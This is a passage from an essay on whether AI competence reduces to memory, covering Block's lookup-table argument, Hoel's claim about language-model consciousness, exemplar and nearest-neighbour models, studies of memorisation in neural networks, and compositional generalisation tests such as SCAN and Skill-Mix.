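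This conclusion depends on the questions being chosen at random. The answers to ten thousand questions, at a hundred characters each, fit in a megabyte. If the machine's makers could have seen the list of questions, the machine could therefore get a perfect score by lookup alone, however difficult the questions are.

Small size alone doesn't show that a system computes its answers, either. Levesque mentions a speaker who answers every remark with "I love the Yankees!", which takes four words of memory and might pass for a fanatical baseball fan. To infer computing from small size, we need a task whose right answers vary from question to question in ways that a simple trick would not reproduce.

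Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, would require a machine both to converse well and to hold its knowledge in compressed form. Compressing information means finding regularities that let a short description replace a long list. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) connect this with inductive learning, which means drawing general conclusions from examples.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Aaronson describes a bolder version of the argument, which other critics had used against Searle. These critics say we could explain how a small, fast program passed Turing's test only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this extremely interesting but declines to endorse it as an account of which programs are conscious. On that account, two programs could behave identically but differ in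 consciousness because one needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation and the other does not.

Aaronson uses the table for a different purpose, to answer people such as the physicist Roger Penrose who think no computer could match certain human abilities. If two people exchange at most 10²⁰ bits before one is convinced that the other is conscious, a table of every such exchange is finite, so some possible program behaves exactly as a person would. Anyone who says a computer could never pass Turing's test must therefore argue that every program able to pass it would be impossibly large, slow or hard to write. Aaronson knows of no compelling evidence for this and sees little prospect of a proof.

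### Block's reply about size

Since Block needs only a logically possible counterexample, the size of his machine does not trouble him. He adds that the limits on storage come from physics, not psychology. We can imagine a world with different physics in which people think exactly as they do here and Block's machine also exists. He suggests it might even exist in our own world, if matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, so that a head-sized store could hold any amount of information. Shieber rejects this suggestion. Work on quantum gravity implies that a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides. Under that limit, the longest conversation the store could cover falls from 27 seconds to 18.

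One could instead define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion in the resources needed. Block replies that this already gives up behaviourism, because it adds a condition on what happens inside. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion, some version of Block's own machine may qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion, people may fail, because nobody knows that human brains avoid it. Finally, he calls the condition ad hoc, since it might fail to exclude other unintelligent machines. His example is a computer that works out your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. It could run for a year on the same equipment as for an hour, and Block thinks it would not be intelligent.

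Shieber denies that the condition is ad hoc, because forbidding exponential storage is a precise way of forbidding memorisation, which is what people object to in Block's machine. This seems right. The particle computer is a much less convincing case than the table, because it would reproduce everything that happens in your brain, including whatever makes you intelligent. Shieber reports that Block came to think he had gone too far in a related claim about a machine that works from a theory of a person's psychology.

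Little disagreement remains between Block and Shieber. Shieber grants that Block's machine is conceivable, and that passing the test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. He claims only that someone who sees a real machine pass a long and unpredictable test can rule out a memorised table with near certainty. Block can accept this. The table's size matters a great deal to what a judge can infer from good answers, though not to what the word "intelligence" means. A judge who has ruled out the complete table still doesn't know whether the machine reasons, adapts answers it has stored for similar questions or relies on a large collection of tricks.

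### The dispute over consciousness

The same disagreement about size has come up over whether language models are conscious. In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that they are too close to lookup tables for any scientific theory to count them as conscious.

Hoel starts from a way to test a theory of consciousness. Researchers compare what the theory predicts from a system's inner workings with what they infer from its behaviour, such as a person's report of seeing a flash. If they replace the system with one that behaves identically but works differently, their inference stays the same. If the theory's prediction changes, the two no longer match, and Hoel regards the theory as falsified. If a theory's predictions depend only on behaviour, they can never conflict with the inferences, so no experiment could count against the theory, and Hoel calls it trivial.

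A lookup table has almost no inner workings, so Hoel thinks only a trivial theory could imply that it is conscious. He links tables to language models through a chain of replacements. A neural network with a single, very wide layer between input and output can approximate a language model's outputs to any desired accuracy, and a table can reproduce that network's outputs. The three systems differ in, for example, their number of layers and how much they compress what they store. But a theory that ties consciousness to one of these differences gives different predictions for systems that behave alike, so Hoel counts it as falsified. He concludes that today's language models are not conscious. On this argument, the compactness that mattered so much to Levesque and Shieber makes no difference.

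Hoel thinks people may escape the argument because they learn continually. A person may respond differently the second time something happens, whereas the table always gives the same output for the same input. He also says replacements for people may be impossible to define or build, while the chain for language models is "literally constructible via known methods".

D'Costa's figures for Pythia show that the last step of this chain cannot be built for even a fairly small model. D'Costa argues that the comparison therefore fails. An abstract table has no behaviour, and nobody can build a physical one to observe, so there is no inference from the table's behaviour to hold fixed. Anyone who observes behaviour like a language model's can infer that something with a good deal of internal structure produced it, which is much the same as Shieber's inference. This falls well short of establishing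 the claim in the essay's title, though, because a system can have plenty of structure without being conscious.

In reply, Hoel compared the table to a mathematically well-defined machine that would refute general relativity. He wrote that physicists could not dismiss such a machine for being too big to build. He added that the table is only the last link in the chain, and that the single-layer network or the shortest program with the same outputs could take its place.

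Hoel is right that a theory can fail on a case nobody could build, just as Block's definition can. But he then cannot use constructibility to separate language models from people. His other replacements don't fully solve the problem either. He turns a table into a single-layer network with one unit for every possible input, which for Pythia means at least 10⁹⁶³⁵ units. Narrower networks may exist, but the theorem he relies on does not guarantee one of a practical size. The shortest program would be small enough, but unlike the table, it isn't obviously mindless, and it may share much of the model's organisation.

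Holding the inference fixed raises a further problem. We infer that people are conscious from their behaviour partly because we assume it has the usual kind of cause. If we learned that a table had produced the behaviour, most of us would withdraw the inference, just as we stop admiring Jones's chess when we find out how he chooses his moves. Hoel himself says that the table isn't conscious. A theory on which the model is conscious and the table isn't would be consistent with his view of the table, so it is odd to count that result as a refutation. He could answer that inferences from behaviour must not depend on assumptions about inner workings, or we couldn't use them to test theories about those workings. But a test that leaves out what we know about the table will wrongly classify it as conscious.

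Another critic, jacktlab, objects in *Did Erik Hoel just disprove LLM consciousness?* that the argument assumes two major positions, illusionism and interactionist dualism, are false. Illusionism holds that consciousness as we usually conceive of it is an illusion, and interactionist dualism holds that a non-physical mind acts on the body.

Hoel's exception for learners has its own difficulty. Block's tree-searching machine has to keep its place in the tree, so its reply to a remark depends on what the judge typed earlier. Hoel defines a static system as one that cannot give different outputs to identical inputs at different times, apart from randomness or changes that the inputs did not cause. By that definition, Block's machine is not static. Hoel need not call it conscious, because he treats continual learning as necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. But he must say how a person's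 learning differs from the machine updating its place in the tree. He suggests that the right kind of learning might not involve reading from and writing to a separate memory, but leaves that idea for future work.

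## Answering a new case from the most similar stored ones

On the similar-case reading, a learner needs only stored cases that are close enough to whatever comes up next, rather than a complete table. How much this idea can explain depends on how many cases the learner needs and what makes two cases close.

### How the procedure works

To answer from similar cases, a person or program describes the new case by a set of features, measures its distance from each stored case, gives closer cases more weight, and chooses an answer according to the weights. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people sort things into categories this way. They assumed that people judge only from the individual examples they have stored, and that each new item calls up the ones that resemble it. Most theories at the time gave some role to knowledge about the category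 as a whole, such as its typical member, or prototype. Psychologists call theories like Medin and Schaffer's exemplar models, and Gordon Logan's theory of practice applies a similar idea to skills.

In the version that *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* sets out, similarity falls exponentially with distance:

similarity = exp(−*c* × distance).

The number *c* controls how steeply it falls. The chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total similarity. For two categories, A and B, this is

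chance of A = (summed similarity to stored As) ÷ (summed similarity to stored As and Bs).

Suppose a forager remembers four mushrooms and now finds one with a brown cap, a ring on the stem and pale gills. Let the distance between two mushrooms be the number of features that differ, and let *c* be 1.

| Stored mushroom | Kind | Features that differ | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown cap, no ring, pale gills | Edible | 1 | 0.368 |
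| Brown cap, no ring, dark gills | Edible | 2 | 0.135 |
| White cap, ring, dark gills | Poisonous | 2 | 0.135 |
| White cap, no ring, pale gills | Poisonous | 2 | 0.135 |

The edible mushrooms account for 0.503 of the total similarity of 0.774, so the forager calls the new one edible with a probability of 65%. If *c* is 2, the probability rises to 81%, because the closest match counts for more. *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning* explains that the exponential curve lets the closest examples dominate, while several close examples still count for more than one. As *c* grows, the procedure turns into the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the answer of the closest stored case.

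The forager has never met this combination of features, so a correct answer counts as generalisation. Exemplar models can also explain why people often classify the most typical member of a category, which they have never seen, at least as well as the examples they studied. The typical member is similar to many of the stored examples. This result once looked like proof that people form prototypes. But researchers usually fit *c* and the importance of each feature to the results, which makes the models very flexible. A good fit shows that stored examples could be enough to produce the behaviour. It doesn't show that people use nothing else, and people can also apply a rule that somebody has told them.

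### What unlimited data guarantees

Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, the nearest-neighbour rule makes errors at most twice as often as the best possible rule. Their theorem is the strongest formal support for the idea that memory is enough at sufficient scale.

Even the best possible rule makes errors when cases that look identical have different answers. Suppose that 90% of patients with a certain set of symptoms have illness A and the other 10% have illness B. The best rule is always to diagnose A, which is wrong 10% of the time. With unlimited records, the nearest record belongs to a patient with practically the same symptoms, who also has a 90% chance of having A. Copying that diagnosis is wrong whenever the two patients have different illnesses, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. In general, if the best rule is wrong with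 probability *r* on such a case, copying is wrong with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), which is at most 2*r* and is zero when *r* is zero. In the example, a majority vote among the three nearest records would reduce the error rate from 18% to about 12%.

The nearest-neighbour rule never works out a general principle about illness, yet even the best possible learner could at most halve its error rate. The theorem assumes that new cases come from the same source as the stored ones, so it doesn't cover an illness that nobody has recorded. It also assumes that the nearest record is practically identical to the new case, and gives no estimate of how many records that takes.

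### How many cases it takes

Suppose each case has *d* features, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and stored cases are spaced *ε* apart along every scale. Covering the whole space takes about (1/*ε*)^*d* cases. At a spacing of 0.1, three features require 1,000 cases and twenty require 10²⁰, which is nearly seven million times the 15 trillion tokens in the training data mentioned earlier.

Fifteen trillion cases spread evenly over twenty dimensions would lie about 22% of the range apart in each dimension. The closest stored case could then easily differ from a new one by a tenth of the range on every feature. Halving the spacing would take about a million times as many cases, compared with eight times as many in three dimensions. Even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* notes that in problems like these, the probability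 of any individual point is exponentially small in the number of dimensions. Answering from similar cases therefore delays the exponential growth that makes a complete table of conversations impossible, but doesn't by itself avoid it.

Real cases are not spread evenly over the possible ones. Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and photographs of faces vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. If only three of the twenty features affect the answer, and the learner knows which three, 1,000 stored cases can serve as well as 10²⁰, although the knowledge of which features matter is not itself a stored case.

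### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar means nothing until we say in what respect. At an airport check-in, an onlooker may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination. None of these comparisons gives the true similarity of the bags.

In the mushroom example, this choice can greatly change the answer. Suppose the forager ignores the cap and gills and counts a difference in the ring as a distance of 3. The poisonous mushroom with a ring now has a similarity of 1 to the new mushroom, and each of the others has a similarity of about 0.05. The probability of calling the new mushroom edible falls from 65% to 9%, although the four stored mushrooms and the formula are the same.

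Exemplar theorists accept that similarity depends on the task. They give each feature an attention weight in their models and assume that people learn to attend to the features that best separate the categories. This is a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty, but it means that part of the forager's competence lies outside the stored examples. The lesson that the ring matters is general, and it applies to mushrooms nobody has picked yet. A defender of memory can reply that the forager has to store this lesson too. That reply works on the all-learning reading, but not on the similar-case reading, which is meant to explain competence by the cases themselves.

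Explaining generalisation by similarity can also be circular. Psychologists often measure how similar two things are by how readily a person or animal extends a response from one to the other. Similarity measured this way can't explain why the response carries over.

### Why a learner may have to memorise rare cases

Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that even a learner with a good representation may need to memorise unusual examples. Pictures of birds, for example, fall into many small groups, such as a particular species seen from a particular angle. A training set will contain just one picture from some of these groups. If such a group makes up about 1/*n* of all pictures, where *n* is the size of the training set, another member is fairly likely to come up later, and remembering the first one's label will help. If the group is far rarer, remembering the label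 is almost useless. The learner can't tell from a single picture which kind of group it came from, so to keep the useful labels it has to memorise the useless ones too.

Feldman measures how much a learner has memorised an example by how much more often it gets the example right after training with it than without it. One of his calculations assumes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 groups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. If there are ten equally common answers, a learner that fails to fit these examples has an error rate on new cases about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible learner, which is about 15%.

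The argument assumes that the learner can't work out the rare example's label from the rest of the data, and that its predictions for one member of a group tend to carry over to the others, as with a nearest-neighbour rule. The memorised example then helps with new cases that resemble it, so the argument supports the similar-case reading rather than exact lookup.

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the training photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then compared networks trained with and without a given photograph. For about 32% of the photographs, including the photograph in training raised a network's chance of labelling it correctly by at least 30 percentage points. Together, these photographs contributed about 3.4 percentage points to accuracy on new photographs, compared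 with 2.6 for a random set of the same size.

Feldman and Zhang also looked for individual training photographs that clearly affected how well networks classified a particular test photograph. They found memorised photographs that did this for 1,462 test photographs, or 2.9% of the test set, and in 1,298 of these cases only one training photograph did. The training and test photographs usually looked alike. This is good evidence that networks sometimes answer from a single similar case, but such cases account for only a small part of their success. Memorisation mattered much less on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many examples and little variety.

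In another experiment, researchers kept a trained network's internal representation fixed and retrained only its last layer on different subsets of the data. This method completely failed to detect which examples the full network had memorised. They conclude that most of the memorisation happens in the internal representation, so the network's measure of similarity and its memory of particular cases are not cleanly separate.

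Later theory also supports the need to memorise one-of-a-kind examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes one such result, based on information theory, but notes that it assumes extreme data in which these examples are central.

### How far stored text predicts new text

Researchers can try this idea with very large stores of text. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a program that predicts the next token by searching such a store. The program finds the longest stretch of text at the end of the current passage that also occurs in the store, then counts which tokens followed it there. Stored text counts as similar only if it contains the same recent words.

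Their full store held 5 trillion tokens, but they measured its accuracy with a store of 360 billion, from which they had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test passages. The program put more than half of its probability on the correct next token 47% of the time. That figure rose above 75% when at least fifteen tokens in a row matched text in the store. A version that looked at only the previous four tokens reached 29%.

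Almost half of the tokens is a lot for a program that only matches and counts, but many of these predictions were easy. The program was good at finishing common phrases and words such as "hippopotamus", but poor at predicting the first token of a name, which often requires knowing a fact. Liu and colleagues also mixed its predictions with those of language models. This made the models better at predicting existing text, but early tests suggested it could make them worse at writing freely, because the program sometimes proposed an irrelevant token that sent the text off course. Counting correct tokens doesn't reveal this problem, because each prediction in the test starts from text a person wrote.

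Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, used a richer measure of similarity. They ran a trained language model over a body of text and, at each position, stored the model's internal representation of the preceding words, a list of 1,024 numbers, together with the next word. To predict a new word, their system finds the 1,024 nearest stored representations and weights the word stored with each by exp(−distance), much as an exemplar model does. It then mixes the result with the language model's own prediction.

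In one test, Khandelwal and colleagues measured the perplexity of a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model alone scored 19.59. With a store of about 3 billion tokens, it scored 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion. The results were still improving when the store reached its full size.

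Two further experiments suggest that much of this improvement came from how the model represents text, rather than from memory alone. On a smaller Wikipedia collection, the store improved perplexity by 1.9 points, whereas matching recent words improved it by only 0.2. Khandelwal and colleagues also trained a network until it predicted every word of its training text correctly. Adding this network's predictions to the original model's improved perplexity by 0.1. Having the text in memory therefore helped very little unless the system could tell which stored passages were relevant. As they point out, any English speaker knows that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same kind of continuation, even without knowing any of his books.

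### Recall and reasoning

A language model can get better at predicting the next word without giving better answers. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added stores of this kind to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens, mostly news and Wikipedia, and the other 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. They report that the stores helped with tasks that need only pattern matching, such as deciding whether a review is positive, but tended to worsen results on tasks that need several pieces of information.

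One question listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets and asked for the total number of instruments. On its own, the model correctly answered 11. With the textbook store, it answered 10, because the retrieved passages included a sentence, ending in 10, about the "total completion time" of a delivery route. Like the question, the passage called for a number, but that number was unrelated to the instruments.

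Another question was which actor had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The store returned actors from *Stargate SG-1* but never combined the two conditions, so the system named the wrong person. Each stored passage was similar to only part of the question.

Geng and colleagues then made retrieval perfect by building stores from the tests' own questions and answers, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. One model's score rose from 56% to 96% on science questions, but only from 24% to 46% on questions people had typed into a search engine and from 25% to 50% on questions that require combining facts. Other neighbours often outweighed the correct answer.

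The paper's title suggests a sharper contrast between recall and reasoning than the results show. Most of the losses were smaller than two percentage points. The gains were also uneven. In two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the same store raised one model's score by 7 points on one test and lowered it by 9 on the other. The mathematics textbooks sometimes helped with film reviews, which Geng and colleagues put down to coincidence. The larger store did little for simple factual questions based on Wikipedia, where it should have done well.

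The models and stores were also small by current standards, and this design only adjusts the probabilities of the next word. Other systems read the retrieved documents before they answer, or have a lookup store built into the network. But more recent evidence points in the same direction. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes research that traced language models' abilities to their training data. Factual questions depended most on memorisation, and more so in larger models, while translation and reasoning led to more novel outputs.

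### Separate cases or general categories?

A network without an added store might still work like an exemplar model internally, keeping its training cases separate and comparing each new input with them. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, offer evidence against this. They trained small language models on only some of the possible sentences in an invented language. The language had 60 words in six categories, and any word could replace another in the same category.

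A model that guessed blindly would need 35.4 bits to encode a sentence. One that had learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no particular sentence would need 20.9. Early in training, the number of bits the models needed fell towards 20.9 both for sentences they had trained on and for new ones. The larger models fell below 20.9 on the training sentences only after much more training on the same data, and by then they were getting worse at new sentences. Wang and colleagues contrast this with Morris and colleagues' account, in which models mainly memorise until they run out of capacity and only then generalise.

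An exemplar model with a high *c* would have favoured the familiar sentences from the start, so the result counts against that version. A model with a low *c* would treat all the words in a category as nearly the same and give familiar sentences almost no advantage, which would make it very hard to distinguish from a model that had learned the categories.

Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, studied diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a random pattern step by step. With little training data, these models could only reproduce images they had seen. With more data, they began to produce blends that matched no stored image, and eventually to generalise. This order seems the opposite of what Wang and colleagues found because Pham varied the amount of data, while Wang and colleagues varied the length of training on a fixed set. In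 both studies, the models relied on particular cases when they had a lot of capacity or training relative to the amount of data.

Pham treats copying and creating as results of the same process, associative retrieval, which is close to Poggio's view. This may be a useful way to describe the mathematics, but if an output that matches nothing in the training data still counts as retrieval, the claim is much closer to the all-learning reading. Pham also cites work showing that one network can memorise facts and learn rules at the same time, the subject of *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026).

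Memorised cases can also be combined to handle new ones. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, extended Feldman's theory to such combinations. They trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest. Networks that processed each digit separately before combining them could add sets of digits that had never appeared together in training. Networks that took in all three images at once did much worse. Zhou and colleagues then introduced characters that each appeared only once in the training data. A network could handle a new pair of these characters only if it had memorised both and its design let it combine them.

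## Combining stored pieces to meet cases never stored

Zhou and colleagues gave their networks new sets of digits with compositional novelty, meaning that every part was familiar but the combination was new. According to an argument nearly four centuries old, no store could prepare a machine for all such cases, because combinations multiply far faster than anyone could collect them.

### Descartes' universal instrument

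In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, René Descartes gave two ways to tell a machine from a person. First, a machine might utter words when something acted on its organs, but it could not arrange words to answer whatever anyone said, as even the dullest people can. Second, it might do some things better than we do, but it would fail at others. Descartes thought a machine needs a separate arrangement of organs for each action, whereas "reason is a universal instrument, which can be used in all kinds of situations".

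Descartes pictured a machine as something like a lookup table, with one arrangement for each situation. Like Shieber, he objected to the number of entries, calling it impossible "for all practical purposes" for a machine to have enough organs for every contingency of life.

The number of possible cases grows quickly with the number of pieces in each. Suppose there are 1,000 familiar pieces, such as words or moves, and each case is a chain of five. If any piece can go in any place, there are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ cases. Someone who met a new one every second would need about 32 million years to meet them all. Each extra link multiplies the number of cases by 1,000 without adding to the pieces that must be stored.

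The argument from compositional novelty then runs as follows:

1. People, and perhaps some machines, reliably handle new combinations of familiar pieces.
2. There are far too many combinations for anyone to store more than a small fraction of them.
3. So this success cannot come from finding the identical case in a store.

This rules out exact lookup for such tasks, but it is weaker evidence against the similar-case reading. Each chain of five has 4,995 neighbours that differ from it in one piece. If the stored chains were spread as efficiently as possible, about 200 billion of them would be enough for every possible chain to match a stored one in at least four pieces. The 15 trillion tokens of training data mentioned earlier could hold that many. But a stored chain that differs in only one piece can still give the wrong answer, as when "left" replaces "right" in a set of directions.

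### Thoughts with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) used arguments of this kind against connectionism. Connectionists explain thinking as activity spreading through a network of simple units, and learning as changes in the strength of the connections between them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argue from productivity. If we ignore limits such as tiredness and lifespan, a person can think an unlimited number of different thoughts with a finite brain. They argue that this is possible only if we build most thoughts from parts, as we build sentences from words. The count above avoids the objection that nobody ever has an unlimited number of thoughts, because 10¹⁵ cases are already too many to store.

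*Connectionism and cognitive architecture* also argues from systematicity, which means that anyone who can think a given thought can also think others with related contents. If you can think that John loves Mary, you can think that Mary loves John. Memorised sentences wouldn't explain this, because a phrase book can include one sentence and leave out the other.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also show that a network can fail to distinguish different thoughts if it represents each one as an unstructured set of features. The thought that John loves Mary might be the set "John as lover, loving, Mary as loved". To cover more verbs, the features have to be more general, such as "John as the one who acts". But then the thought that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally has the same features as the thought that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Adding features such as "the one who loves Mary" would separate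 the two thoughts, but the network would then need about as many features as there are sentences. This is a problem for the similar-case reading too, since two cases can match on every feature and still require different answers.

Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thoughts. Their argument makes it likely that thoughts have parts, although people are less systematic than it suggests. It doesn't show that a network can't learn to use parts. They accept that someone could wire up a network to work as a Turing machine, but they would attribute its thinking to the structured symbols rather than to the network.

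### Adding with 200 entries

Addition shows how a small store can handle more cases than could ever be stored. A table with an entry for every combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1 has 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. Each entry gives a digit to write down and a new carry.

Adding 47 and 85 starts in the right-hand column with a carry of 0. The entry for 7, 5 and 0 is "write 2, carry 1". In the next column to the left, the entry for 4, 8 and 1 is "write 3, carry 1". The third column is empty, so the entry for 0, 0 and 1 gives a final 1, and the answer is 132.

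Adding twenty numbers takes nineteen such additions, each adding one more number to a running total. The total of twenty ten-digit numbers never has more than twelve digits, so each addition uses the table at most twelve times. Adding up any of the 10²⁰⁰ lists that Levesque's impossible book would have to contain therefore takes at most 228 uses of the table.

Levesque describes a slightly different version. His short book has a table of 100 sums and four procedures, which use the table about 600 times. He also points out that the table could cover larger or smaller chunks of each number. With a carry included, the trade between storage and work looks like this:

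| Digits handled at once | Stored entries | Uses of the table |
|---|---|---|
| One binary digit | 8 | 722 |
| One decimal digit | 200 | 228 |
| Two decimal digits | 20,000 | 114 |
| Ten decimal digits | 2 × 10²⁰ | 38 |
| The whole list | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |

Handling two decimal digits at a time instead of one halves the number of steps but makes the table a hundred times as large. Handling ten at a time removes only another 76 steps, and the table would then be at the limit of what Levesque thought anyone could build.

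In 1936 Turing described machines that work in this way. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape divided into squares. It reads one square at a time, and the table determines what it writes, which way it moves and what state it enters next. The adding table is almost a Turing machine. Its two possible carries are the states, and its hundred pairs of digits are the symbols. Adding longer numbers uses more tape but doesn't require any new rules.

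The tape is also a kind of memory, but it holds the work in progress rather than past experience. Someone who knew all 200 entries but had nowhere to keep the carry or the running total could not calculate with numbers of more than one digit.

Turing also showed that one machine can do the work of any other if somebody writes the other machine's rules on the first machine's tape. This undermines Descartes' assumption that each action needs its own arrangement of organs, because a single arrangement can follow any set of instructions, although somebody or something still has to supply them.

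### Is the rule itself memory?

One view is that a learned rule is itself a memory. A pupil learns the rule for carrying just as they learn the table, and can forget it in the same way. Turing's machine keeps its rules and the numbers it works on together on one tape. Chollet, a prominent critic of the idea that memory is enough, agrees about addition. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2024 interview, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that people who learn to add memorise a program they can then reapply.

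The other answer is no, because the rule isn't a record of any case. Hardly any of the sums it can solve have ever come up, so nobody could have stored their answers. A stored rule also does nothing until something carries it out. A second stored rule for carrying out the first would also need something to carry it out, so at some point the system has to act without consulting another rule. In Levesque's room, the person does this by finding the row and column and copying the entry.

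Both answers are true of the adding table. Someone who defends memory can fairly say that almost everything specific to addition is stored, since the same person could follow a book about something else. But in saying so they give up the idea that more experience produces competence. Once someone has the 200 entries and the rule, memorising a million more sums would only save time. Levesque says we credit the owner of the short book with knowing how to add because one more page could extend it to lists of any length.

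Pupils usually get the rule from a teacher. A harder test is to work out a rule from examples alone and then use it on pieces never seen combined.

### Commands a network had never met

In *Generalization without systematicity*, Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, a test of whether a system can combine pieces it has learned to handle new cases. It has 20,910 commands made from 13 words, and each command stands for one sequence of actions. "Jump around right", for example, means turning right and jumping, four times over. They trained recurrent networks of 180 different designs, five times each. These networks read a command word by word and then produce the actions one at a time.

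| Commands kept back for the test | Accuracy of the best design |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Combinations that use "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Combinations that use "jump" | 1.2% |

On the random test, one design still got about 93% right after training on only 4% of the commands. This is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks, because the networks mostly had to join halves of commands that had appeared in training. Even with 2% of the commands in training, every simple command in the test, meaning one without "and" or "after", had also occurred in training, eight times on average.

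In the "jump" test, the training data included "jump" only on its own, but "run", "walk" and "look" in all kinds of combinations. The networks almost always failed on commands such as "jump twice", which a person who knows what "run twice" means has no trouble with. "Turn left" was much easier because the action of turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the training data already combined it with other actions.

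Lake and Baroni measured how similarly one network represented different commands, on a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction. "Run" was close to "look", at 0.73, but the command most like "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other actions, so what it had learned about them didn't carry over. Showing it combinations with "jump" helped, but it needed more of them than someone who had grasped the rule probably would. It got 38% of the remaining combinations right after eight examples and 88% after thirty-two.

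One network that did well on "turn left" correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on the shorter "jump right and turn left". Such errors fit Lake and Baroni's conclusion that the networks mix and match familiar material without extracting systematic rules.

The result depended partly on the network and the test. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) found that well-tuned networks with attention, which focuses on the relevant parts of the input, could generalise to some degree. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tested new combinations of words whose use the networks had already learned, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), that work found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their errors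 showed no systematic pattern.

Lake and Baroni suggested in their first paper that networks might learn to find shared rules if they trained on many different tasks governed by similar rules. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they tested this by training a standard network on a constantly changing stream of tasks that required it to combine parts. They compared seven models with people and reported that only the network trained this way was both as systematic and as flexible as people. Models built from explicit symbols were perfectly systematic but too rigid, and ordinary networks were flexible but unsystematic. Devitt, in a 2023 news report on the study, adds that the network also outperformed GPT-4, a leading language model of the time.

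This largely answers Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that such networks cannot be systematic. It also gives some support to the view that intelligence is mostly memory, because the network became systematic through experience. But the network had to learn how to combine things, since the answers to one task would be of little use in the next.

*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a similar experiment with combinations of colours and animals. After practice on many tasks, a network could infer the rules of a new task from a few examples in its input and apply them to combinations not included in those examples. Like people, it did better when examples of the same kind were grouped than when they were mixed. It worked out the rules from the examples rather than retrieving them from its parameters, which stored its ability to infer them.

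### Too many combinations to have been seen

SCAN's designers control everything a network learns from, but nobody can easily check all the text used to train a large language model. In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) therefore used a counting argument. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, that were almost certainly in a model's training text because Wikipedia covers them, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, they picked a topic and *k* skills at random and asked a model to use all the skills in a text of at most *k* − 1 sentences.

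Five skills from the list can be combined with one topic in about 7.9 billion ways. A list of 1,000 skills would give more than 10¹² sets of five, even before choosing a topic. The task is hard for people too. The researchers took more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of the questions with two skills, 52% of those with four and 36% of those with five, counting the best of three attempts at each question. Another version of the test removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the text mentioned by name. There GPT-4 scored 12% with five skills and 8% with six, while Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, scored zero with four.

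Yu and colleagues then estimated how many of the combinations GPT-4 could have met in training. They put the average frequency of a skill in ordinary text at no more than 0.0144 and that of a topic at no more than 0.0022, in a collection of at most 50 billion sentences. If skills and topics occur independently, the share of combinations that appear somewhere in the collection is at most

0.0144^*k* × 0.0022 × 5 × 10¹⁰.

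GPT-4 could have seen about 7% of the five-skill combinations. It scored 12%, so even if it had succeeded on every combination it had seen, more than a third of its correct answers must have used new ones. For six skills, it could have seen only about 0.1% of the combinations, so nearly all its correct answers used new ones.

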